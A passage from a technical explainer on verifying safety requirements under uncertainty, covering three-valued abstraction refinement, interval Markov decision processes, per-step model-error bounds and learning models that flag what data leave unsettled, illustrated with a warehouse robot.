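*Soundness* means that every definite verdict holds in the concrete system. It requires the input groups at each abstract state to together include every concrete input. The function on bit vectors must also cover every result of the real function, and a label may be definite only if all the concrete states that the abstract state covers agree on it. The concrete system is then at least as complete as the model, because every transition in either has a counterpart in the other.

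*Monotonicity* means that no refinement loses a definite verdict. Splitting an input replaces one next state with several, each at least as complete as the old one, and every old transition still has a counterpart. Keeping a bit that the tool previously discarded has the same effect. Monotonicity holds only if the function never gives a vaguer result for a more precise state, and if finer states inherit the input splits already made at coarser ones. Otherwise the tool could gain a bit in one place and lose a distinction in another.

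*Completeness* means that the loop ends with a definite verdict. This requires finitely many concrete states and inputs, and each refinement must actually change the model. In the worst case, the tool keeps every bit and tries every input separately. At that point the function must be exact and every label known, so the model is the concrete system, which has no unknowns. With infinitely many states or inputs, the tool might keep refining forever.

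### Which kinds of growth disappear

Onderka and Ratschan implemented the method in an open-source tool, machine-check, and used it to compare three strategies. The *naive* strategy uses no abstraction and tries every input in every state. *Input splitting* leaves inputs unknown until they matter but keeps every bit it can calculate. The *decay* strategy also lets the calculated bits turn into X until they matter, as in the landing-gear table. Their evaluation showed that the method can mitigate exponential growth, and the way the strategies work determines where it can do so:

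| What grows | Naive | Input splitting | Input splitting with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| n input bits that do not affect the verdict | 2ⁿ inputs | no growth | no growth |
| a k-bit counter that does not affect the verdict | 2ᵏ states | 2ᵏ states | no growth |
| a k-bit timer that must run out before recovery | 2ᵏ states | 2ᵏ states | 2ᵏ states |
| n input bits of which an even number must be 1 for recovery | 2ⁿ inputs | 2ⁿ inputs | 2ⁿ inputs |

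The counter in the second row starts at a known value and goes up by one at each step. No input affects it, so input splitting cannot leave its value unknown and has to follow it through every value. For a twenty-bit counter, that is more than a million states, even though the counter is irrelevant to the question. Decay replaces the counter's value with an unknown and never needs to restore it.

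If the timer in the third row determines when recovery becomes possible, the tool needs its exact value at every step, and no strategy helps. The last row is difficult because a bit vector can record individual bits but not a relation between them. As long as one of the n bits is X, the number of ones could be odd or even, so the tool has to split all n bits. An abstraction with separate states for "even" and "odd" would avoid this, but someone would have to choose it in advance.

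Decay adds work on small systems. With decay, the faulty landing gear took three refinements. Input splitting alone would start from the known state 010 and need only one refinement, splitting the lever input in that state, which leads directly to 010, 011 and 111. The naive strategy would visit the same three states without any refinement. Decay saves work only if much of the information it discards turns out not to matter.

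In the sample run in docs.rs' *machine-check 0.7.1*, the tool made 156 refinements before finding that a property did not hold. It generated 470 states and 626 transitions, of which 161 states and 318 transitions were in the final model. It discarded the other states, about two-thirds of the total, because later refinements replaced them with more precise ones.

Machine-check can also verify machine code, the instructions that a processor executes. An add-on describes the ATmega328P, the chip in the Arduino Uno R3 hobby computer, and lets the tool check simple programs for it. Recovery requirements are useful for such devices, which may run unattended for years. The tool is still far from routine industrial use. The European Union's Next Generation Internet initiative lists the tool's status as "Early research demo" in *Machine-check usability*.

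The proofs also cover the framework, not every line of the tool's code. The changelog in docs.rs' *machine-check 0.7.0* lists soundness fixes in version 0.3.0 and a monotonicity fix in version 0.4.0. A verifier used in a safety case therefore needs to be checked too, or to produce proofs that a separate, much simpler program can check.

### Unknowns that splitting cannot remove

All these methods use the concrete system during refinement. CEGAR replays a path on it, Shoham's method calculates transitions from it, and machine-check runs the system's next-state function on more precise values. Refinement removes an unknown that comes from coarseness because the concrete system contains the missing detail.

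The same refinement loop doesn't settle a verdict that is unknown because of missing knowledge, as the unobserved warehouse shortcut shows. "Always clear" is ⊥ at the depot because the label "clear" is unknown in the shortcut. A tool can split the shortcut state into "shortcut, clear" and "shortcut, collision", but the detailed model doesn't specify which of the two the depot leads to, because nobody has looked. Both transitions can only be may-transitions, so the verdict is still unknown. The split has moved the missing information from the label to the two transitions. A must-transition to the set of both states doesn't help either, because "clear" is true in one and false in the other.

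Grumberg describes a case between the two. When a system has several components, a model of the whole may take too much memory, so a verifier can treat each component as a partial model of the whole. Propositions that belong to another component are ⊥, and every transition is a may-transition, because another component might block it. If the verdict on any component is definite, it holds for the whole system. If all the verdicts are unknown, the verifier combines only the parts of the components that those verdicts depend on.

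Splitting one component, however finely, cannot settle a proposition that belongs to another. The verifier settles it by adding the other component's model, which is possible because someone has already written one. If the other component were a crowd of people whose behaviour nobody had studied, there would be no model to add.

The completeness result assumes that every label is known once the tool has reached single concrete states, so it offers less for a world model with marked gaps. If the most detailed model contains ⊥, refinement can at best recover that model's verdict, which may be "unknown". As long as the detailed model keeps its gaps marked, a tool can detect this case by tracing the unknown verdict back to its source. If the source is a label that is ⊥ even for a single concrete state, further splitting cannot help, and the tool should report the state and the proposition so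 that somebody can supply data or expert knowledge.

Refinement can give a wrong answer if the modeller mistakenly represents ignorance as an input. Suppose an input bit represents whether the door to the robot's only refuge is locked. The tool splits the bit into its two values, finds a path through the open door and reports that recovery is always possible, although the door may have been locked for years. Inputs, like nondeterminism, are suitable only for things that vary while the system runs.

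Refinement does not correct an omission that the detailed model does not mark, because every abstraction of that model inherits it. If the model leaves out a door, the refinement loop may even reach "true" sooner, because it has one fewer route to examine.

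## Unknown probabilities: intervals and sets of models

Sometimes even the most detailed model is missing a probability. Nobody can promise that a warehouse robot will never hit anything, so an operator may instead require the probability of a collision on a trip to be at most 5 per cent.

Suppose staff know that collisions happen on between 0.1 and 1 per cent of trips through the corridor, but know only that the figure for the shortcut is between 0 and 30 per cent. "Always clear" is then false for the corridor, where collisions sometimes happen, and unknown for the shortcut, where they may never happen. The corridor therefore gets the worse verdict in a model that records only what is possible, although it is the only route sure to meet the 5 per cent limit.

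An ordinary probabilistic model has a different fault. It needs one exact probability for every transition, so the computed risk is either within the limit or above it, and the verifier never returns "unknown". If the modeller has only a range for the shortcut and enters its midpoint, 15 per cent, the verifier returns "false".

### Interval Markov decision processes

An *interval Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process with a range for each probability instead of a single value. As Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) define it in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, it has these parts:

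- A finite set of states, one of which is the starting state.
- A finite set of actions.
- A lower and an upper bound on the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, for every s, a and s′.
- A list of propositions, with labels that say where each one holds.

For each state and action, the lower bounds must add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, so that at least one probability distribution fits between them. Δ(s, a) is the set of all distributions that fit.

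The bounds also constrain one another. If the robot has a probability of at least 0.8 of getting through the shortcut safely, the probability of a collision cannot exceed 0.2, even if the modeller set a higher upper bound. *Don't Know in Probabilistic Systems* (Fecher, Leucker and Wolf, 2006) calls the operation that removes such impossible values a *cut*.

Probability intervals extend the may- and must-transitions of earlier models. A transition whose lower bound is above zero certainly exists, like a must-transition. If only the upper bound is above zero, the transition may or may not exist. An interval of [0, 0] rules it out.

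### The lowest and highest probability of harm

For a robot with a fixed policy π, the verifier calculates the highest probability of a collision by working backwards. Let H₀(s) be 1 if s is a collision state and 0 otherwise. Collision states keep the value 1, and every other state gets a new value in each round:

Hₖ₊₁(s) = max over p in Δ(s, π(s)) of Σ p(s′) · Hₖ(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′. After k rounds, Hₖ(s) is the highest probability of a collision within k steps, starting from s. Replacing "max" with "min" gives the lowest probability, L. This is the *robust Bellman recursion*, with a collision in place of the usual rewards.

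Δ(s, a) usually contains infinitely many distributions, but the verifier needs only its corners, the distributions that push probabilities to their bounds. Even these can be numerous. In an example from Bahmani and colleagues, a state with 21 possible successors has almost 3.9 million corners. Fortunately, the verifier can find the right one by sorting:

1. Give every next state its lower bound.
2. Hand out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state and filling each one up to its upper bound before moving to the next.

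Suppose a junction leads to three places with these collision risks:

| Next state | Collision risk from there | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loading bay | 50% | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| crossing | 10% | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| corridor | 1% | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The lower bounds sum to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 of the probability to assign. In the worst case, 0.1 goes to the bay and 0.2 to the crossing, and the risk at the junction is 9.5 per cent. In the best case, all 0.3 goes to the corridor, and the risk is 2.8 per cent.

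If the robot's policy has not yet been chosen, a planner who wants a guarantee picks the action whose highest possible risk is lowest. Of the original two routes, that is the corridor, where the risk is at most 1 per cent. A planner who compared the lowest possible risks would choose the shortcut, because its risk might be zero.

### Three verdicts on a limit

With a limit λ on the probability of harm, the two results give the verdict:

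- True if H ≤ λ, because every distribution in the model then respects the limit.
- False if L > λ, because every distribution then breaks it.
- Unknown if L ≤ λ < H.

Both routes illustrate this with λ at 5 per cent. For a series of trips, the limit applies to the probability of at least one collision in the whole series, and the recursion adds one trip per round:

| Route | Trips | Lowest risk | Highest risk | Verdict |
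|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 1 | 0.1% | 1% | true |
| corridor | 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | true |
| corridor | 6 | 0.6% | 5.9% | unknown |
| corridor | 52 | 5.1% | 40.7% | false |
| shortcut | 1 | 0% | 30% | unknown |
| shortcut | 52 | 0% | over 99.9% | unknown |

The corridor's verdict stays unknown from the sixth trip to the fifty-first. The shortcut never gets a definite verdict because its lowest possible risk remains zero.

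The calculation uses the worst probability at each visit to a state, even if it differs between visits. *Model Checking Markov Chains in the Presence of Uncertainties* (2006) contrasts this with a second reading, in which each interval contains one fixed but unknown probability. The second reading suits the shortcut better if its traffic never changes. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the two readings give the same value for a large class of problems, including the probability of eventually reaching a given state, because the worst choice is the same at every visit. An answer of "unknown" about a limit on that probability therefore loses no precision, because one completion of the interval model respects the limit and another breaks it.

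### Unknown labels and merged states

A probabilistic model can also contain places where nobody knows whether a collision will happen. Fecher and colleagues combine unknown labels with intervals. They sort paths into those that definitely contain a collision, those that definitely avoid one and those that leave the matter open. "Collision probability at most 5 per cent" is then:

- True if the paths that definitely avoid a collision have a probability of at least 95 per cent under every permitted distribution.
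- False if the paths that definitely contain one have a probability above 5 per cent under every permitted distribution.
- Unknown otherwise.

A model with small gaps can therefore still give a definite verdict. Suppose the robot crosses an uninspected yard on at most 2 per cent of trips and collides elsewhere on at most 1 per cent. At least 97 per cent of trips definitely avoid a collision, so the verdict is true even though nobody has inspected the yard. If the robot might cross the yard on 10 per cent of trips, the verdict becomes unknown. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (Arora and Rao, 2017) uses three truth values in a similar way for systems with unfinished or possibly faulty modules.

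Fecher and colleagues developed their method mainly to merge states. The lower bound on the transition probability between two merged states is the smallest probability with which any state in the first group moves into the second, and the upper bound is the largest. If one state in a group of two moves to another group with probability 1/4 and the other state never does, the merged transition gets the interval [0, 1/4]. They prove that a definite verdict on the merged model also holds for the original.

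Merging loses precision here too. In one of their examples, a system follows one of two distributions. The total probability of moving to u or w is 0.6 under the first and 0.4 under the second, so it is true that this probability is at most 0.6. The intervals, however, allow the higher probability of u from one distribution to be combined with the higher probability of w from the other. These add up to 0.7, so the verdict becomes unknown.

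Katoen, Klink and colleagues, in *Three-Valued Abstraction for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2007), extended the method to systems in which the time spent in each state is random. In a small example, the original system reaches its goal within 0.3 time units with a probability of about 0.904. After states are merged, the verifier can only establish that this probability lies between 0.881 and 0.904. It can still prove that the system meets a requirement of at least 0.88, but it can't determine whether the system meets a requirement of at least 0.9, although the original does. They also analysed a queue with no maximum length, merging all lengths from n upwards. The bounds moved closer together as they raised n from 1 to 9.

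A finer model doesn't always help, however. *Three-Valued Abstractions of Markov Chains* (Huth, Piterman and Wagner) shows that a system can satisfy some probabilistic formulas even when no finite abstraction of this kind can prove that it does. The paper also identifies a sizeable class of formulas for which a suitable finite abstraction always exists.

### What current tools can check

Software for these models has matured only recently. The 2023 comparison of probabilistic verification tools had a category for uncertain probabilities, but *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) lists only one participating tool in that category, PRISM, and no experiments.

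Meggendorfer and colleagues have since compared their own tool with PRISM on models with intervals:

| Model | States | Their tool | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| firewire | 46,878 | 78 s | 111 s |
| frozenlake | 22,500 | 52 s | 25 s |
| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 60 s | 68 s |
| brp | 217,155 | 88 s | 40 s |

On other models, their tool handled more than a million states in under a minute. It doesn't list the corners of each set. On a model of a 100-by-100 frozen lake, it took 6 seconds, while a competing tool that lists the corners timed out after 15 minutes.

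The times for PRISM are not quite comparable, because its answers come without a guarantee. The recursion approaches the true value from below, and PRISM stops once the values barely change, so it can underestimate the risk, which is the dangerous error when checking a safety limit. For example, if a robot runs indefinitely with a one in ten million chance of a collision at each step, a collision is certain eventually. But a tool that stops when no value changes by more than one in a million would stop at once and report almost no risk. Meggendorfer and colleagues also calculate a second sequence that approaches the true value from above, and stop when the two are within one in a million of each other. A verifier should check the limit against that upper sequence before declaring it met.

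Bahmani and colleagues tested more complicated requirements, such as reaching a target repeatedly. Their drone models had 787 to 2,430 states and up to 14.9 million transitions, and their spacecraft models had up to 7,200 states. On one 1,600-state model, their exact method converged after about five iterations.

A million states is still small for a world model, since twenty independent yes-or-no facts produce that many. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) works with models built from separate components, and reports exact solutions and markedly better accuracy. The gap between the upper and lower probabilities matters as well as the speed. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) uses the average gap as its measure of error for the tool IntervalMDP.jl. If the gap is wide, many limits will fall inside it, and the result for those limits will be unknown.

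### Sets of distributions and Knightian uncertainty

An interval model represents Knightian uncertainty because it contains a set of distributions without assigning probabilities to them. But separate intervals cannot represent a connection between two unknown probabilities, such as one always being twice the other (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). Robust Markov decision processes generalize interval models by allowing sets of any shape.

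Connections between unknown probabilities can change a verdict. Suppose a forklift driver always keeps left or always keeps right, and nobody knows which. A driver who keeps left has a 4 per cent chance of hitting the robot on its way out and none on its way back. For a driver who keeps right, the reverse is true. If the verifier uses a separate interval of 0 to 4 per cent for each leg, it treats one unknown as two, as with "p or not p". The highest risk for the round trip is then 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8 per cent, so the verdict on the 5 per cent limit is "unknown". The correct verdict is "true", because the risk is exactly 4 per cent whichever side the driver keeps to.

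Most tools nevertheless assume that the sets for different states and actions are independent, a property called *rectangularity*. They do so because the general problem is strongly NP-hard without such an assumption, as *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, argues that rectangularity is in some sense the weakest assumption that keeps these models tractable. Assuming it makes results less precise but no less safe, since dropping a connection only adds distributions to the set.

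Dalrymple and colleagues point to two lines of work on combining probability with Knightian choices, which have no probabilities attached. One is the compositional semantics of Jack Liell-Cock and Sam Staton, who study programs that contain both random draws and Knightian choices. A common approach represents the meaning of each program as a convex set of distributions, which is a set that contains every mixture of its members. This has an awkward consequence. For example, a robot might toss a fair coin to pick the left or right lane when a forklift is in one of them and nobody knows which.

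If the forklift's lane comes first in the program, the chance that both are in the same lane is exactly one half. If the coin toss comes first, the forklift's lane may depend on the result, so the chance can be anything from 0 to 1. The two statements are independent, so their order should not matter. Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by giving each Knightian choice a name. The program then has one distribution for each possible combination of named choices, and the answer is one half in either order. Reusing a name also records that two parts of a model depend on the same unknown. In the driver example, both legs would use the name "the driver's side", and the verifier would get 4 per cent.

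Names are right for fixed facts, such as the driver's habit. If the driver can see which lane the robot has chosen and react, the wider answer is correct. Suilen and colleagues discuss the same issue for robust models, where the result can depend on whether the worst-case choice can respond to the agent's latest action.

The other line of work is Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making. A standard Bayesian learner has a list of complete hypotheses about the world and may make serious mistakes if none of them is true. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of distributions that describes some regularities and leaves everything else open. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result. Intervals alone don't provide a rule for learning from new observations or a way to choose between such hypotheses. But the theory is so general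 that it is hard to compute with, and it is not a ready-made verifier.

### Outcomes missing from the list

All the verification methods above need a list of possible next states. Meggendorfer and colleagues make this explicit in their main guarantee, which requires the modeller to know exactly which next states can occur, though not their probabilities. Their method for other models allows a listed state to have probability zero, but the modeller still has to list every state that might occur.

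The list can easily be too short when a model is learned from experience. Bahmani and colleagues call a model *stable* if each transition either has a lower bound above zero or is impossible, and their fastest methods work only for stable models. They note that learned models are naturally stable because every observed transition gets a positive probability. But a stable model must then treat any transition that nobody has observed as impossible, which the lack of observations does not prove.

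Wider intervals on the listed outcomes do not account for unlisted ones, because the probabilities of the listed outcomes still add up to 1. The modeller has to leave some probability for unlisted outcomes, for example by adding a transition to s⊥, the state in which everything is unknown, with an interval from 0 to some bound δ.

In the corridor, the highest collision risk is 1 per cent, so the verdict on the 5 per cent limit stays true as long as δ is at most 4 per cent. But the modeller must also lower the minimum share of trips that end in delivery. A minimum of 99 per cent already implies that surprises are rare. If at least 0.1 per cent of trips also end in a collision, at most 0.9 per cent is left for s⊥, whatever δ is.

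### The per-step allowance for error

Dalrymple and colleagues' allowance for model error does the same thing at every step. If a policy certainly meets its specification in a model, we can add a transition to s⊥ from every state, with a probability between 0 and ε. If the verifier counts everything after s⊥ as a failure, the lowest probability of success over n steps is then (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is their formula.

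Their footnote describes ε as the probability that the model is wrong "per step". The formula needs a more exact condition, namely that the chance of an error at each step is at most ε *given everything that has happened so far*. Other readings give very different results:

| What ε = 0.001 means over 1,000 steps | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|
| the chance of an error at each step is at most 0.001, whatever has happened before | about 37% |
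| the overall chance of an error at each step is at most 0.001, but errors may be connected in any way | 0% |
| with probability 0.001 the model is wrong throughout, and otherwise it is always right | 99.9% |

The second row includes a fault that is certain to happen once during the run, at a random step, even though its chance of happening at any particular step is only one in a thousand. The third row describes a mistake in the model's basic structure, such as a forgotten door. A longer run doesn't increase the probability that the model is wrong in this way, so multiplying by (1 − ε) for every step is too pessimistic.

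One way to satisfy the condition in the first row is to bound the *total variation distance* between the model and reality. This is the largest difference, across all events, between an event's probability in the model and its real probability. If a collision has probability 0.5 per cent in the model and 0.6 per cent in reality, and delivery is the only other outcome, the distance is 0.001. The formula holds if the distance is at most ε at every step, whatever the history.

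Someone still has to supply ε. If the world model is a simplification of a more detailed model, a program can calculate ε. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes* (2018) starts from such a one-step error and carries it forward over k steps. That error measures the distance between the two models, so it excludes any errors in the detailed model. A probability distribution over rival theories can also yield an ε, but only for errors that at least one of the theories describes.

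An ε can also come from observation, but this takes a lot of data. A 95 per cent guarantee over 1,000 steps needs an ε of about 1 in 19,500. To support that with 95 per cent confidence, an operator would need roughly 58,000 independent steps without an error, all under the conditions in which the robot will work. For conditions that nobody has observed or described, ε can only be a judgement, and a safety case should present it as one.

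A single ε for the whole model is also needlessly conservative, because ignorance is rarely spread evenly. The modeller can instead set a tiny upper bound on the probability of moving to s⊥ in a corridor with years of records, and a large one in a yard that nobody has inspected. The robust Bellman recursion then applies each bound only as often as the robot visits the place it covers, so the yard's bound does not affect the result for a robot that stays out of the yard.

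## Learning a model that records what the data do not settle

In a small model, people can enter intervals and ⊥ labels by hand. In a large one, most entries have to come from data, so the learner (the program that builds the model) must mark the entries that the data don't settle, which it can do most simply by counting.

### Counting uneventful passes

Suppose the robot has gone through the shortcut n times without a collision. If the risk per pass is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is the p that solves

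(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Any higher risk would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty.

| Clean passes | Upper bound on the risk per pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | about one in a million |

With no passes, the interval runs from 0 to 1 and excludes no value. An operator who sets a 5 per cent limit gets "unknown" until the 59th clean pass and "true" from then on. After n clean passes, the upper bound is close to 3/n if n is more than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

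Multiplying (1 − p) by itself assumes that the passes are independent. Suppose forklifts use the shortcut on one day in five, at random, and on those days hit the robot on every pass. The long-run risk is 20 per cent per pass. If the robot makes all 59 passes on one day, it has an 80 per cent chance of a clean record, which would lead the operator to wrongly put the risk below 5 per cent. With one pass a day for 59 days, the chance of a clean record would be about two in a million.

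The formula also assumes that p stays fixed. If a new tenant moves in with more forklifts, the old passes no longer support the bound, no matter how many there were.

The 95 per cent confidence applies to each bound separately, so in a model with a hundred learned bounds, up to five could be wrong on average. To be 95 per cent confident in all of them together, the modeller can require 99.95 per cent confidence in each, which raises the number of clean passes needed for a 5 per cent limit from 59 to 149.

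A Bayesian would start from a prior distribution over the risk instead. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that priors meant to express no information can give conflicting estimates. After 59 clean passes, for example, the expected risk is 1.6 per cent under a prior that treats every level of risk as equally likely, but 0.8 per cent under the Jeffreys prior, another common choice. They also warn that cautious upper bounds can distort later calculations. For instance, an operator who compares routes by their upper bounds will favour the route with the most data, even if it is more dangerous. Upper bounds are therefore a poor way to choose routes, but a verifier that has to prove a limit on the risk still needs one.

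### Predicting only when every hypothesis agrees

Counting treats each place separately. A learner that knows how cases are related can sometimes answer for one it has never observed. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set out a framework for such learners, known as KWIK. The learner starts with a *hypothesis class*, a set of functions from inputs to outputs that includes the true one. Each round then goes as follows:

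1. The environment picks an input, which may be the most awkward one possible.
2. The learner predicts the output or returns ⊥.
3. A prediction must be within ε of the true value. One worse prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ.
4. After a ⊥, the learner observes the output, possibly with noise.

The total number of ⊥s must also stay within a bound, so the learner cannot avoid failure by returning ⊥ for ever.

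One of their examples is a bar with one instigator, who starts a fight whenever present, and one peacemaker, who always prevents it. The owner knows this much but not who they are. With three patrons, Ana, Ben and Cleo, there are six hypotheses. The *enumeration* learner predicts only if all the remaining hypotheses agree:

| Who is in the bar | What the hypotheses predict | Answer | Observed | Hypotheses left |
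|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | two say fight, four say no fight | ⊥ | fight | 2 |
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | both say no fight | no fight | nothing | 2 |
| Ana | one says fight, one says no fight | ⊥ | no fight | 1 |

After the first fight, the learner can deduce that Cleo is the peacemaker. It can therefore predict a quiet evening for all three, a group it has never seen. The last row leaves Ben as the instigator.

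Each ⊥ eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses outputs ⊥ at most N − 1 times. With ten patrons there are 90 hypotheses, so it outputs ⊥ at most 89 times, whereas a learner that memorized every group might output it 1,024 times.

Noise slows learning. To estimate the probability that a coin lands heads, Li and colleagues use (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses, which comes to 738 for an error of at most five percentage points (ε = 0.05) with 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05). The 59 passes were enough only because no collision occurred and the operator just needed an upper bound on the collision probability.

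For some classes, the number of ⊥s is exponential in the number of inputs. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives an example in which exactly one combination of n yes-or-no inputs has a positive label. Suppose a robot has twenty yes-or-no sensors, and exactly one combination of readings always precedes a collision. In the worst case, the learner returns ⊥ for 1,048,575 combinations before it can identify the dangerous one. A learner that predicted "no collision" until it saw one would make only one mistake, but that mistake would be failing to predict a collision.

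Allowing some mistakes can reduce the number of ⊥s, within limits. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies a setting where an adversary inserts some of the T inputs and the learner may abstain on those without penalty. For any α between 0 and 1, some adversary can force the learner to make either about T^α mistakes or about T^(1−α) needless abstentions. With a million inputs and α = ½, that means on the order of a thousand mistakes or a thousand needless abstentions.

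### Permitting only actions that the data prove possible

A related method learns which actions a robot can take. Planning programs describe an action by its *preconditions*, which must hold beforehand, and its *effects*, the facts it changes. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, learn both from records of successful runs:

1. Start with every fact and its negation as preconditions of every action, which makes all actions impossible, and with no effects.
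2. For each recorded use of an action, delete every precondition that did not hold just before it.
3. Add as an effect anything that was not true before the action and was true afterwards.

Suppose the robot has driven through a gate twice:

| Run | Gate | Lights | Battery | Preconditions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | on | full | gate open, lights on, battery full |
| 2 | open | off | full | gate open, battery full |

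If the robot needs only an open gate, the learned model is too cautious, because it forbids the trip on a half-empty battery. But it never permits an action that would fail. The learner deletes a precondition only after the action has worked without it, so all the true preconditions remain.

A missing effect does no harm either. The learner can miss an effect only if the effect already held before every recorded use of the action. The effect is then still listed as a precondition, so it already holds whenever the model permits the action. Juba and colleagues also prove that no other safe model consistent with the same records permits more.

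The amount of data doesn't affect safety, since a learner with no records permits nothing. It affects how useful the model is. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model can solve all but a share ε of solvable problems like those in the records, if the number of recorded runs is at least

(1/ε)(2K ln 3 + ln(1/δ)).

K is the number of ways the kinds of fact can apply to an action's objects, added up over all kinds of action. Each of these facts can appear positively, negatively or not at all in an action's preconditions, and likewise in its effects, so there are 3²ᴷ possible models. In a small delivery problem, where a truck can move, load and unload, K is 6. With ε and δ both at 5 per cent, the bound is 324 runs, however many trucks and packages there are.

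In practice the learner needed far fewer. It recovered the exact model from a single run in eleven of twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, and from two runs in the other. In the largest version of one domain, Floortile, it needed 16 recorded actions, while FAMA, an earlier method without a safety guarantee, needed 52.

These domains suit the method well because actions have fixed effects, the learner observes every fact without error, and preconditions are simple lists. Juba and colleagues note that safe learning seems to be impossible if the environment is random and different facts have different, unknown error rates. Safe learning can also require many observations when an action's effects depend on circumstances. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) describes a case in which any safe learner has to observe at least three-quarters of the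 possible goals (PDDL is a standard language for planning problems).

#### Cautious and permissive models

Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, keep a permissive model beside the cautious one. It allows an action unless the data show that it must fail, so it can also learn from failures. Suppose the robot tries the gate when it is closed, with the lights on and a full battery, and cannot get through. Of the two remaining candidates, only "gate open" did not hold, so it must be a true precondition. The two models now give:

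| Situation | Cautious model | Permissive model | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| gate open, battery full | allowed | allowed | must |
| gate open, battery not full | forbidden | allowed | may only |
| gate closed | forbidden | forbidden | none |

A plan that works in the cautious model works in reality. If no plan works even in the permissive model, none exists. If a plan works only in the permissive model, whether it works in reality is unknown. Aineto and Scala prove that both models converge on the true one, given enough examples.

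If the robot may try any action, the verifier needs the permissive model to check "always clear", because that model includes every transition that might exist. If the robot takes only actions that the cautious model allows, their outcomes are known, so the verifier can check them exactly.

The comparison also shows which experiment would fill the gap, namely driving the robot through the open gate on a half-empty battery. Running it is reasonable if failure would stall the robot, but not if failure would cause a collision.

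### Bounding harm over plausible theories

One failure can refute a hypothesis about fixed effects. When outcomes are random, evidence usually just makes some theories less probable than others. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how a system can bound the risk of an action without knowing which theory is true. Their method for data that need not be independent works like this:

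1. Rank the theories by posterior probability, meaning their probability given the data so far.
2. Keep each theory that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it.
3. Take the highest risk of harm that any remaining theory assigns to the proposed action, and reject the action if this exceeds the limit.

Here is an invented example for one trip through the shortcut:

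| Theory | Posterior | Share of itself and those above | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| no forklifts | 60% | 100% | 1% |
| occasional forklifts | 30% | 33% | 2% |
| busy at some hours | 8% | 8.2% | 20% |
| main forklift route | 2% | 2% | 50% |

The posterior-weighted average risk is 3.8 per cent, so a system that used the average would approve the trip under a 5 per cent limit. With α at 5 per cent, the first three theories remain and the bound is 20 per cent, so the system rejects the trip. With α at 10 per cent, only the first two remain and the system approves it.

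The guarantee requires α to be less than δ times the true theory's prior probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory then stays in the set at all times, and the bound is never below the real risk. This is because, when the true theory generates the data, the probability that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as that doesn't happen, its posterior is above α, which is enough to keep it in the set.

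Bengio and colleagues use only the highest risk. A verifier that also calculated the lowest risk could give the same three verdicts that are possible with an interval model. In the example with α at 5 per cent, the risks run from 1 to 20 per cent, so the verdict would be "unknown".

The method does not need counting's assumptions of independence and a fixed risk, but its own conditions are demanding. The list of theories must be countable and include the true one with a prior above zero, and the system must compute the posterior accurately. If the true theory's prior is one in a thousand and δ is 5 per cent, α must be below 0.00005, so even very improbable theories can remain and determine the bound.

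This caution reduced the agent's reward in the paper's experiment. The agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, with 1,024 possible hidden rules for the rewards. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the device exploded and the episode ended. Over 10,000 episodes per setting, the system rejected almost every action when α was very small, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as the plain average over theories, and sometimes led to both more explosions and less reward. The experiment therefore supports the bound as a conservative check, but not as a better way to balance safety against usefulness.

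Some theories make identical predictions as long as everything goes well. In one example from the paper, "harm" could mean that harm occurred or that somebody recorded it. Their predictions differ only if the recording fails, so accurate records cannot separate the two theories. With a small enough α, both are likely to remain in the set until a recording fails, and the bound covers both.

### When the truth is not in the hypothesis class

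All these guarantees assume that the learner's hypothesis class contains the truth. Even the simple count has one, in which every pass has the same independent risk. The truth was outside that class because forklifts came on one day in five, so the risk was not the same for every pass.

Suppose this assumption fails in the bar. Nobody there is an instigator or a peacemaker, but Ana and Ben dislike each other and fight whenever they meet. The learner still observes a fight between Ana and Ben and a quiet evening with Ana alone, so it still concludes that Ben is the instigator and Cleo the peacemaker.

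| Who is in the bar | Learner's prediction | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | fight | no fight |
| Ben, Cleo | no fight | no fight |
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | no fight | fight |

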